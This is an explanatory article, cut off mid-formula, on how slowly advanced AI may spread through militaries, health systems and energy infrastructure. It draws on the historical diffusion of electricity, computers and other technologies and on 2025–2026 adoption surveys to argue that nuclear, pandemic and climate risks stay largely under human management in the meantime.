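# Slow adoption of advanced AI and the persistence of nuclear, pandemic and climate risk

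## The claim that slow AI adoption leaves older dangers in human hands

The claim is that even very capable artificial intelligence (AI) may take decades to spread through militaries, health systems and energy infrastructure, and that until it does, people will manage the dangers of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change largely as they do now, well or badly. It is a reply to the view, held by some people in the technology industry and philanthropy, that AI will solve these dangers fairly soon or change the world so much that they stop mattering. If that view is right, work on these dangers is less valuable today, because far better tools will soon take it over.

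Optimists about AI and climate differ in how far they go. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace, along with founding a space colony and discovering all of physics. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, quotes the passage, in which Altman concedes that this would happen incrementally. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, came closer to proposing a policy. When an interviewer asked him whether the industry could power AI without wrecking climate goals, he answered that the world would miss those goals anyway. Tom's Hardware, in *Former Google CEO says climate goals are not meetable*, took him to mean in its headline that AI companies should be unshackled so that AI can solve warming. Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*,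 likens this attitude to religious fervor, in which no amount of money or carbon emissions is too much.

A more careful version of the argument is that a shorter wait for world-changing AI reduces the danger even if AI does nothing about nuclear weapons in particular. If nuclear war could break out in any year, waiting fifteen years instead of fifty leaves less time for one to start before AI arrives. This assumes that AI's arrival would change the world so much that the old risk no longer counts, which critics dispute.

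### What the terms mean

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The term owes much to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. His short definition covers any AI that "precipitates a transition" at least as large as the one that farming or industry brought about. His longer one lists kinds of system that would probably qualify:

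- AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centered technology advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

The two definitions differ on whether AI must already be in wide use. AI that has *precipitated* a transition has, by definition, already spread. AI *capable of performing* most paid work could sit in a data center while hospitals and utilities run as they did the year before. We can therefore infer less about war or warming from a forecast of capability than the word "transformative" suggests, and treating the two definitions as interchangeable assumes away the lag between capability and adoption. The term is also hard to interpret.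 Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who meet the short definition misunderstand it, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that nobody has made it obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

The term "conventional hazards" covers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, as distinct from dangers that AI itself creates, such as an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The two groups overlap, since AI could make a war or a pandemic more likely.

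Four more terms describe how a technology such as electricity gets from an idea to an effect. *Invention* is the creation of a new method or device, such as the dynamo, which turns motion into electric current. *Innovation* turns the invention into something people can buy and use, such as Thomas Edison's central generating station or a motor fit for a workshop. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use it, as when a factory owner orders the motor. *Diffusion* is the spread of adoption to more and more factories, while work habits, training and laws change around them. The effect also depends on how much each adopter uses the technology. A mill that installed electric lamps but kept its steam-driven looms had adopted electricity but gained fairly little from it.

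In an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply these four terms to AI and argue that it will diffuse over decades, as electricity did. They cite the economic historian Paul David's finding that the productivity benefits of electric power did not show up in the statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first power station opened. The dynamo already worked, but factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around the production line.

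### The argument in four premises

The reply can be set out like this:

1. Capability is not use. An AI system that can do a job changes nothing until somebody gives it the job.
2. The systems that govern the conventional hazards, among them nuclear forces, health agencies and electric utilities, adopt new technology slowly.
3. AI reduces a hazard only once people use it in those systems.
4. The hazards continue in the meantime.

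Until advanced AI is widely adopted, the size of these dangers therefore depends mainly on human decisions and existing equipment, so work to reduce them keeps much of its value even if transformative AI arrives soon.

Hardly anyone, including people with the highest hopes for AI, denies that a technology can be capable without being used. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his essay on the benefits such AI could bring, he also insists that intelligence is not "magic fairy dust". Cells divide at their own speed, data may not exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, and a well-behaved AI would respect people's laws and habits. Access to a technology can also shrink. In *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?*, researchers at the think tank Rethink Priorities give the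 example of HIV. Scientists have produced extraordinary treatments, but political change in the United States has taken away money and infrastructure that delivered them.

Empirically, the claim rests mostly on the slowness of the systems that govern these dangers, and no general law of technology settles how slow they are. Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are costly, but their essay leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Their finding therefore cannot be assumed to hold for nuclear command, though it seems to fit. Hospitals, missile forces and power lines each need separate evidence, because findings about one do not establish how slowly another adopts AI.

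The third premise is the easiest to overstate, because AI might lower a danger without being adopted by the institution nominally in charge of it. If AI helped a start-up design a very cheap home battery, households could cut emissions while the local utility kept its old software. The premise holds only if "those systems" includes newcomers who do the same work another way, and then what matters is how fast newcomers can move. They have plenty of room in energy and some in medicine, but almost none in nuclear weapons, because no private organization can lawfully take over a state's launch procedures.

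The conclusion also leaves open how long adoption will take. If it takes two years, the argument is sound but has almost no practical importance, whereas if it takes thirty, most people now working on these dangers will spend the rest of their careers in a world that is still adopting AI. The conclusion doesn't rebut those who think the older dangers will become irrelevant because uncontrollable AI will soon kill everyone. They could accept all four premises, since an AI takeover need not wait for institutions such as utilities to adopt AI.

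Rethink Priorities offers a historical warning against the milder idea that AI will shake everything up. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilization reduced to barbarism, or a single world government holding all the major weapons. None of these happened, and conventional arms, diplomacy and treaties still mattered in the nuclear age. One failed forecast proves little about AI, but the bomb was as abrupt as any technical break in the twentieth century, and most older institutions survived it. Rethink Priorities suggests thinking of an AI transition as many separate events spread over time and place, which is roughly what the four premises require.

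### Three separate waits

"Lag" can mean three things. The *capability lag* is the time until AI exists that could do the job. The *adoption lag* is the time from then until the relevant institutions use it. The *outcome lag* is the time from that use to a change in the physical world, such as fewer emissions, fewer infections or a less fragile warning system.

Suppose a company finishes an AI system in 2030 that plans power transmission networks better than any team of engineers, which ends the capability lag. A regional grid operator then checks the system against years of its own records, the regulator decides whether customers' money can be spent on its recommendations, and the planners learn to work with it. By 2035 they rely on it. Crews then have to build the lines, and emissions fall only when those lines carry enough wind and solar power for coal plants to run less. If the first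 large line opens in 2042, the first ton of carbon dioxide is avoided twelve years after the AI was able to do the planning.

The waits can overlap, so adding them up gives an upper limit on the total delay. A regulator can write rules for AI planning tools before good tools exist, and a utility can buy land for a power line before settling its exact route. Early versions of a system also do some good before the best version arrives.

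Most forecasts about "AI timelines" concern only the capability lag, and a short capability lag does not by itself shorten the other two lags. It may leave more of them still to run. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sketches a future in which transformative AI comes early, before governments and industries other than software have adopted much AI. On this picture, the world would have only three years to prepare for a breakthrough that came in three years, whereas if it came in twenty, institutions would already have spent two decades using weaker systems.

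### Dangers that recur and dangers that accumulate

The harm done by waiting differs between the hazards. Nuclear war or a pandemic could begin in any year. Analysts describe such dangers by a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At an illustrative hazard rate of 1 percent, the world faces a 1 percent chance this year and, if nothing happens, the same chance next year. Long waits are still dangerous because the risk recurs every year, but a year without a disaster does not raise the risk in later years, and a remedy that arrives late works in full from the day it arrives.

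Warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted over time, and each year of delay adds to that total for all later years. A perfect clean-energy system in 2045 would stop the total from growing, but reducing it would require an affordable way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Amodei lists atmospheric carbon removal among the technologies that AI may improve.

A ten-year lag would probably pass without a nuclear war, but a war would be catastrophic, possibly bad enough to delay or prevent the AI that people were waiting for. Warming over the same ten years would almost certainly cause a loss, though only a partial one. The two kinds of risk overlap somewhat, since arsenals can grow during the wait, which raises the yearly chance of war, and a hotter climate makes some disasters more likely in any given year. They still differ enough to rule out a single verdict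 on all three hazards.

### Where people disagree

The clearest disagreement is over how long the lags are and whether they exist at all. In a February 2026 interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called diffusion "cope", meaning a comforting excuse for what the models still cannot do (Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He argued that employers pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages even though hiring people is slow and risky. An AI worker could read a company's files in minutes and share what it learned with every other copy of itself, and the company could hire any number of copies of one it had already vetted. Such workers should be easier to hire than people. On this view, adoption is slow because AI is not yet good enough, and the lag would largely vanish once it was.

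Amodei answered that AI is spreading much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which a developer can set up easily. Large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups because they must first put it through legal, security and compliance reviews. Amodei sells AI and has good reason to play down delays, so his admission carries some weight. But his evidence is about firms buying software, and a grid operator or an air force could take longer.

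People also disagree about whether AI itself will shorten the lags. Amodei thinks it will. He argues that physical and human limits will constrain AI at first, but that it will find ways around them over time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments or by helping to reform clinical trials. He guesses that AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He does not make a comparable prediction for the other two hazards. On climate, he expects AI to make mitigation much cheaper and so weaken many of the objections to it, though he grants that technology is not the only obstacle. On war, he sees "no strong reason" to believe that AI will favor peace, since it can help both sides of a conflict. Even a leading advocate of the fast view therefore makes the full claim only for disease. Where the obstacle is a rival government,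 each side's gains from AI may simply offset the other's.

Finally, people disagree about whether AI will raise the hazards while institutions are still adopting it. The fourth premise assumes that the dangers carry on more or less as before, which may be too optimistic. In the comments under their essay, the researchers at Rethink Priorities suggest that would-be attackers today are held back mostly by not knowing how to make a biological weapon, so restrictions on buying the ingredients help only somewhat. If AI supplies the knowledge, those restrictions become far more valuable. Attackers also have no regulator to satisfy and no legacy software to integrate, so the adoption lag may be shortest for them. Controls on the sale of ingredients would then matter most in the years when attackers were already using AI but health ministries were not.

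## How long earlier general-purpose technologies took to spread

People who expect AI to spread slowly reason mostly from history, especially the history of general-purpose technologies. These have many uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as electricity and the computer did. Economic historians have studied a few of them closely, especially the electric motor in American factories. Other economists have estimated adoption lags for dozens of technologies in more than a hundred countries. Both kinds of research find delays of decades, but they measure different delays, and neither gives a figure that applies directly to AI.

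### The S-shaped adoption curve

If we plot the share of people or firms using a new technology against time, the line often looks like a stretched S. A few adopters start, many more follow in quick succession, and the last holdouts trickle in. The usual formula for this shape is the logistic curve, in which exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

A(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

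Here A(t) is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by year t. The midpoint m is the year when that share reaches one half, and k is the speed of adoption. The share grows by k × A × (1 − A) per year, fastest at the midpoint, and takes about 4.4/k years to go from 10 to 90 percent. If m is 2040 and k is 0.2, adoption passes 10 percent in 2029, grows by 5 percentage points a year at its fastest, and passes 90 percent in 2051. If k were 0.4, going from 10 to 90 percent would take 11 years instead of 22. The early part of the curve is almost identical to exponential growth, so the first few years of data are a poor guide to when adoption will slow down.

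Economists use the curve largely because of a study of hybrid corn, a crossbred seed that gives higher yields. American farmers took it up at very different times in different places. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the data for each state and crop reporting district. He described each area by its origin (when adoption got going), its slope (the k in the formula) and its ceiling (the share at which adoption levels off, which the formula above sets at 100 percent). Adoption began years later in some areas because breeders first had to develop hybrids suited to the local soil and climate, and seed companies had to start selling there.

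*Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation* (Griliches, 1960) attributed much of the regional difference in adoption to how profitable the new seed was in each place. Griliches also found an S-shaped curve in the growing use of farm machinery such as combines and corn pickers. The curve describes adoption but doesn't explain it. Looking back on this work, Griliches noted that time in his curve was essentially exogenous, meaning that it came from outside the model. The formula doesn't fix the rate of spread, k, so a more profitable technology can spread faster.

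Economists still disagree about why adoption follows an S-shaped curve. Some think firms differ, so those with the most to gain adopt first and the rest wait until the technology is cheaper or better. Others compare adoption to an epidemic, in which firms learn from neighbors that have already adopted. Falling prices would speed up AI adoption if the first explanation is right, and visible successes would speed it up if the second is right.

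### Electric motors in factories

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, asked why productivity was growing so slowly despite rapid invention in microelectronics and other fields. He looked for an answer in the electrification of American factories, a case that writers on AI have cited ever since.

In a factory of the 1870s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The whole network turned all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped in a whole room or even the entire plant. Operators spent much of their time tightening belts and filling oilers.

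Manufacturers probably began driving machinery with electricity in 1883, a year after Edison started selling power. At first they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left almost everything else, including the shafts, unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw power from a dam upriver, but the motor still had to turn all the shafting. In large plants, steam often remained cheaper.

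The next step was *group drive*. Engineers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so a factory could run only part of its equipment. Then came *unit drive*, in which each machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts disappeared. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why unit drive was worth far more than the energy it saved. Walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting, so firms could put up lighter, single-story buildings. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant in a line instead of back and forth. They could also refit one department while the others kept running.

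Around 1900, nearly two decades after the first central stations opened, electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David. David and Wright put the share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. For about three decades before 1919, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to combined inputs of labor and capital) grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

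Factories were slow to electrify largely because the old ones still worked. Owners could rarely justify scrapping a sound building designed around its shafts just to get better motors, and motors in the old building delivered only part of the benefit. Electricity was also fairly expensive until 1914–1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. In the 1920s firms invested heavily again, and many built new plants designed for unit drive.

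David and Wright credit other changes besides electricity for the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and new laws in the 1920s kept it from resuming. After 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices in general, than a decade earlier, so employers hired more carefully and workers stayed longer. Henry Ford was openly promoting his assembly line in the same years. The gap of nearly forty years between Edison's first station and the productivity gains therefore combines the waits for cheap power, for old buildings to wear out, for engineers to work out a better layout, and for a labor market that rewarded that layout.

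### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." David (2000) reports in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* that American total factor productivity grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966. From 1966 to 1989, as computers moved from specially built rooms to ordinary desks, it grew by 0.04 percent a year.

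David argued that the computer's productivity gains were real but would come only after a long and costly transition. Other economists thought that the statistics were missing the gains, or that enthusiasts had oversold the computer. A new general-purpose technology needs new equipment, skills, forms of organization, regulations and habits, and setting these up "typically requires decades, rather than years". Productivity can fall before it rises, because firms meanwhile spend money on failed experiments and old equipment becomes less productive.

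Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later named this dip the *productivity J-curve* and linked it to how statisticians measure output. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology put a lot of work into redesigning processes and training people, and the statistics mostly leave out the value of that work. If a warehouse company with 100 employees assigns ten of them to reorganize its operations around a computer system, it ships perhaps a tenth less that year for the same wages. It looks less productive, although it has built something valuable. Years later, the new system lets it ship much more, and it then looks more productive than it really is, because the figures include the extra shipments but not the earlier investment that made them possible. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

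Flat productivity figures in the early years of AI are therefore poor evidence that firms are not adopting it, since heavy adoption can also produce flat figures. We can't infer from the J-curve when productivity will rise, or that it will. An AI project that fails also costs money and produces nothing, so in its first few years it looks much the same in the data as one that later succeeds.

American productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, nearly thirty years after the first microprocessors. The delay was somewhat shorter than with the dynamo. Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) recounts that retailers and wholesalers made large gains once they had redesigned their supply chains around data, with Walmart as the standard example.

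### Adoption lags in many countries

Electricity and computers might be unusual cases that historians remember because they spread slowly. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) looked for a general pattern in data on 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, including railways, telephones, electricity, cars, MRI scanners and the internet.

Records often don't show when a technology first reached a country, so researchers have inferred the date from the shape of the curve of its use over time. The use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then more slowly. If one country's curve is still steep when another's has flattened, the country with the steeper curve probably started later. For steam and motor ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The first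 American steamboat patent dates from 1788, so the American adoption lag is 25 years.

The average lag was 47 years in this manuscript and 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn published in 2010. The manuscript's median was 35 years, and the lags varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54 percent of the variation and differences between countries only 18 percent, so the choice of technology to compare AI with matters more than the choice of country.

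The estimates are also rough. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairs of country and technology but could use only 836. They set aside 394 because the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology's invention.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to separate when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used, covering 25 technologies and 139 countries. On a chart of each country's telephone lines relative to the size of its economy over time, the curves have much the same shape, but some lie further to the right and some lie lower. They treat a shift to the right as a later start and a downward shift as less intense use.

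One study found an average lag of 42 years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. Once non-Western countries had a technology, they used it 47 percent as intensively as Western countries. Over two centuries, adoption lags fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use grew, and it is larger for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. In the study's model, these patterns account for 75 percent of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. The study does not cover why intensity diverged, but its results suggest that a technology can reach almost every country soon after its invention while a few countries get most of the benefit.

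Fink, Menéndez and Raffo bring the estimates closer to the present by adding mobile networks and clean energy in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper. They cover 31 technologies and 139 countries and find an average lag of 41 years. The table gives their results for eight technologies. Its last column shows the lag in a country that adopted later than 90 percent of the countries with usable estimates.

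| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) | Lag in a slow country (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 92 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 71 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 66 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 65 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 17 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 38 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 9 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 4 |

Digital technologies have clearly spread faster than the others, while solar power and electric cars have spread slowly for their age. Fink and colleagues also find that the gap in intensity of use has begun to close for technologies invented after 1990. But the only such technologies in their data are 2G, 3G and 4G networks, which they measure by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not those people use it.

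### Technologies that spread in a few years

Smartphones spread quickly. Apple's first iPhone went on sale in 2007, and about ten years later most American adults owned a smartphone. Everett Rogers, whose work popularized the study of diffusion in 1962, listed features that make people adopt something new sooner. In Arena Magazine's summary, it should be clearly better than what it replaces, fit what people already value and need, be easy to use and try, and have results that others can see. Smartphones did well on all of these. They worked on existing mobile networks and replaced phones that people already expected to replace every few years. Each buyer could also decide alone.

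The tractor appeared in 1892 but had reached only 4 percent of American farms by 1920. Farmers had to find the money for a large machine, and they already had horses that could pull a plow, much as mill owners had shafts that still worked.

War production was fast for different reasons. American factories built fewer than 10,000 aircraft in 1940 and more than 90,000 in 1944. The government was the main customer, promised to buy the output, and paid for much of the new plant. In early 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars, which freed factories, workers and materials. Because the country was at war, few people in a position to object did so. Even then, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, begun in 1941, did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Aircraft were also a mature invention by then, so the wartime effort shows how quickly a government can increase production of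 something engineers already know how to make. That is easier than getting thousands of organizations to work in a new way.

Some of these conditions could hold for AI. A chatbot resembles the smartphone in that anyone with a phone can try it today. A government that saw AI as decisive in a crisis could act as it did in 1942, though it would still have to train people and test the systems. Outside emergencies, the technologies that spread quickly were mostly products that a person could adopt without anyone else's permission, and very little in a missile force or a power grid can be adopted that way.

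### How far the history applies to AI

Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, base their forecast for AI on computers and the internet as well as electricity. The trend in the data is evidence against a simple version of that forecast. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster, on average, if it was invented ten years later, and that the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Extending the trend from the internet's six-year lag in the table would give a lag of zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s, which can't be right. Comin and Hobijn say that the trend cannot go on forever. But the 45-year average is a poor guide to AI too, since it includes steamships and railways.

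Software also avoids some of the delays that slowed the spread of electricity. A firm can use an AI system through the computers and networks it already has, without waiting for a power station to be built or for its own building to wear out. It still has to wait for people to reorganize their work, and reorganizing work produced the largest gains in factories that adopted electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a product can be available to everyone at once while habits and workflows change slowly. They doubt that technologies spread faster now than they used to. Surveys show that Americans adopted generative AI sooner than personal computers, but personal computers cost far more, and many people who have tried generative AI use it very little.

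Much of the dispute is about what counts as "adopted". The lags in the table run from a technology's invention to the time a country starts using it, so two years for 4G doesn't mean that most people had it after two years. *World Technology Usage Lags*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, instead measures how many years earlier the United States used a technology as intensively as a given country does. It finds lags that are often as long as the country's lag in income per person. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, reports that technologies don't follow a logistic curve when measured by how much people use them. The curve may therefore describe the share of hospitals that have bought an AI system quite well but be a poor guide to how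 much care the system affects.

The starting date can change the measured lag just as much. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although electric cars were on American roads around 1900. If a hospital begins using a language model in 2027, its lag will be about seventy years counted from the first neural networks in the 1950s, ten from the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, and five from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The adoption lag that matters for nuclear, pandemic and climate risk starts only when an AI system can do the job, and few historical lags have been measured that way. Griliches's study of hybrid corn comes close, because it separates the wait for a suitable seed from the speed at which farmers then adopted it.

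The cross-country studies leave out technologies that failed. Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted. Inventions that few countries took up are therefore missing from the average lags, which makes new technology seem to spread faster and more reliably than it does. This supports the case for slow adoption only somewhat, because the argument over AI and nuclear, pandemic and climate risk already assumes an AI that works very well, and successful technologies are the fairer comparison for such an AI. The omission matters more for particular tools, such as an AI system for forecasting outbreaks or running a grid, which health agencies and utilities may try for several years and then drop.

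## How fast AI is spreading, and where it is held back

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on earlier technologies and on what slows AI in particular. Their median outcome is that AI spreads over decades, but they attach no probabilities to it. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, so its eventual effect could still be very large.

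### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI methods (general techniques, such as large language models), applications (products that use them) and adoption each have their own speed limit. They think their forecast would hold even if methods improved without limit, because AI does good or harm mainly once people deploy it.

Applications lag partly because an AI system may be able to do a task without doing it dependably, a problem called the "capability-reliability gap". If an AI agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, doesn't catch its own mistakes, and makes them independently of one another, it will finish a 100-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time. Developers close the gap by letting a system learn from its mistakes, which is quick only where mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess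 in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. That process took more than two decades because developers could expand each round only as far as safety allowed.

Much of what an organization knows is also unwritten. A control-room operator may know which alarms are usually false, and a model can't learn that from the manual. Developers therefore have to repeat some of the learning in each sector, and sometimes in each organization. Privacy rules can stop a hospital from sharing the data that would help. Gaining new knowledge about people is slower still, since it may require drug trials or policy experiments that societies won't let AI developers scale up quickly.

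Regulation adds to the delay. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly defend such limits, citing a hospital tool that failed. Epic, which sells medical-records software, developed a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. That input revealed the answer in old records, but it could not help warn a doctor who had not yet acted.

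The example is better evidence that caution is needed than that caution is common. Hundreds of American hospitals were already running Epic's model when researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. Hospitals can evidently adopt AI quickly when it comes with software they already use, and they may do so before anyone has checked it properly.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, a critic accepts much of this argument and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. But the critic objects to calling AI normal on the grounds that it spreads slowly, arguing that slow adoption is a fact about institutions and reveals little about what AI is or what it will have done in fifty years. For nuclear, pandemic and climate risk, the concession about slow adoption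 matters more than the objection, because how long adoption takes depends on those institutions.

Some of the critic's other points suggest a shorter lag. The critic compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, and argues that surveys of adults miss businesses that build AI models into their own software. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that general models have not removed the need to write product code by hand, but the critic answers that Claude Code now writes about 90 percent of its own code. The critic also notes that Garry Kasparov championed teams of a human and a machine after losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, and says that by about 2013 the human added nothing. If human reviewers also stopped adding anything in other work, one of the main limits on AI adoption would disappear.

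### Any use, hours of use and profit

Published estimates of AI adoption in the United States in late 2025 range from 18 to 78 percent because they measure different things. Access is wide, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. But access and occasional use do not guarantee that an organization produces more.

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys and finds that their estimates differ mostly because of whom they count. The Census Bureau surveys firms, and 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of the total but employ 56 percent of workers, and they have the highest adoption rates. Weighting the Census Bureau's answers by employment therefore raises the adoption rate from 18 to 32 percent, according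 to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The best regular source on how intensively people use AI at work is a quarterly survey of workers, whose latest results appear in the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| Measure (United States) | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce at firms that have adopted AI | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
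| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for work daily | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | The FRED Blog |
| Work hours saved | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.2% | The FRED Blog |

The Census Bureau's figures on AI use by firms from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable, because the Bureau changed its question that month. It had asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and it then asked about "any of its business functions", which include accounting and marketing. Adoption had reached only about 10 percent under the old question by September 2025, so most of the apparent jump to 17 or 18 percent came from the wording. Reported use in manufacturing rose by 159 percent with the change. On the new question, the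 share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 percent in early November 2025 to 24.6 percent by early October 2026, in the series compiled by Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that the rate had reached about 41 percent among firms with at least 250 employees. It also reports that, because of a presidential order, the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question from October 19. The overall rate was 24.2 and then 25.0 percent in the first two surveys after that change, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

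The hours figures come from asking people who used generative AI for work in the past week how many days they used it and roughly how long on each day. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, describes answers in broad bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, so the totals are approximate. The totals imply about two and a half hours of use and 53 minutes saved per worker in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. The share of hours was 4.1 percent in late 2024, so use is becoming more intensive as well as more common.

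Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that scores for how exposed each occupation is to AI's capabilities explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses AI. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it is also consistent with the rival view that AI still lacks abilities that employers need and that the scores don't measure.

Effects on firms' results are harder to find. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of their firms, 69 percent used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

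McKinsey, the consulting firm, surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion were scaling AI agents in some part of the business, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22 percent. Eighty percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as in 2025. This could reflect the productivity J-curve, in which firms pay for reorganization before they benefit from it, or AI could be doing less for companies than their employees believe. The respondents who gained most had redesigned their work around AI, much as factory owners redesigned their buildings around electric motors. However, McKinsey sells advice on such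 redesigns, and a survey can't show that the redesign caused the profit.

### From faster coding to more software

Software is the best place to look for AI's effect on output, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step of the work. Developers bundle small changes into *commits*, then submit a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes before merging them into the main code. Eventually they publish a *release* that people can install.

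He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Developers began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after adoption while using colleagues to remove company-wide trends. Their preferred model is roughly

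log(y) = developer effect + month effect + β₁ × (using AI) + β₂ × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

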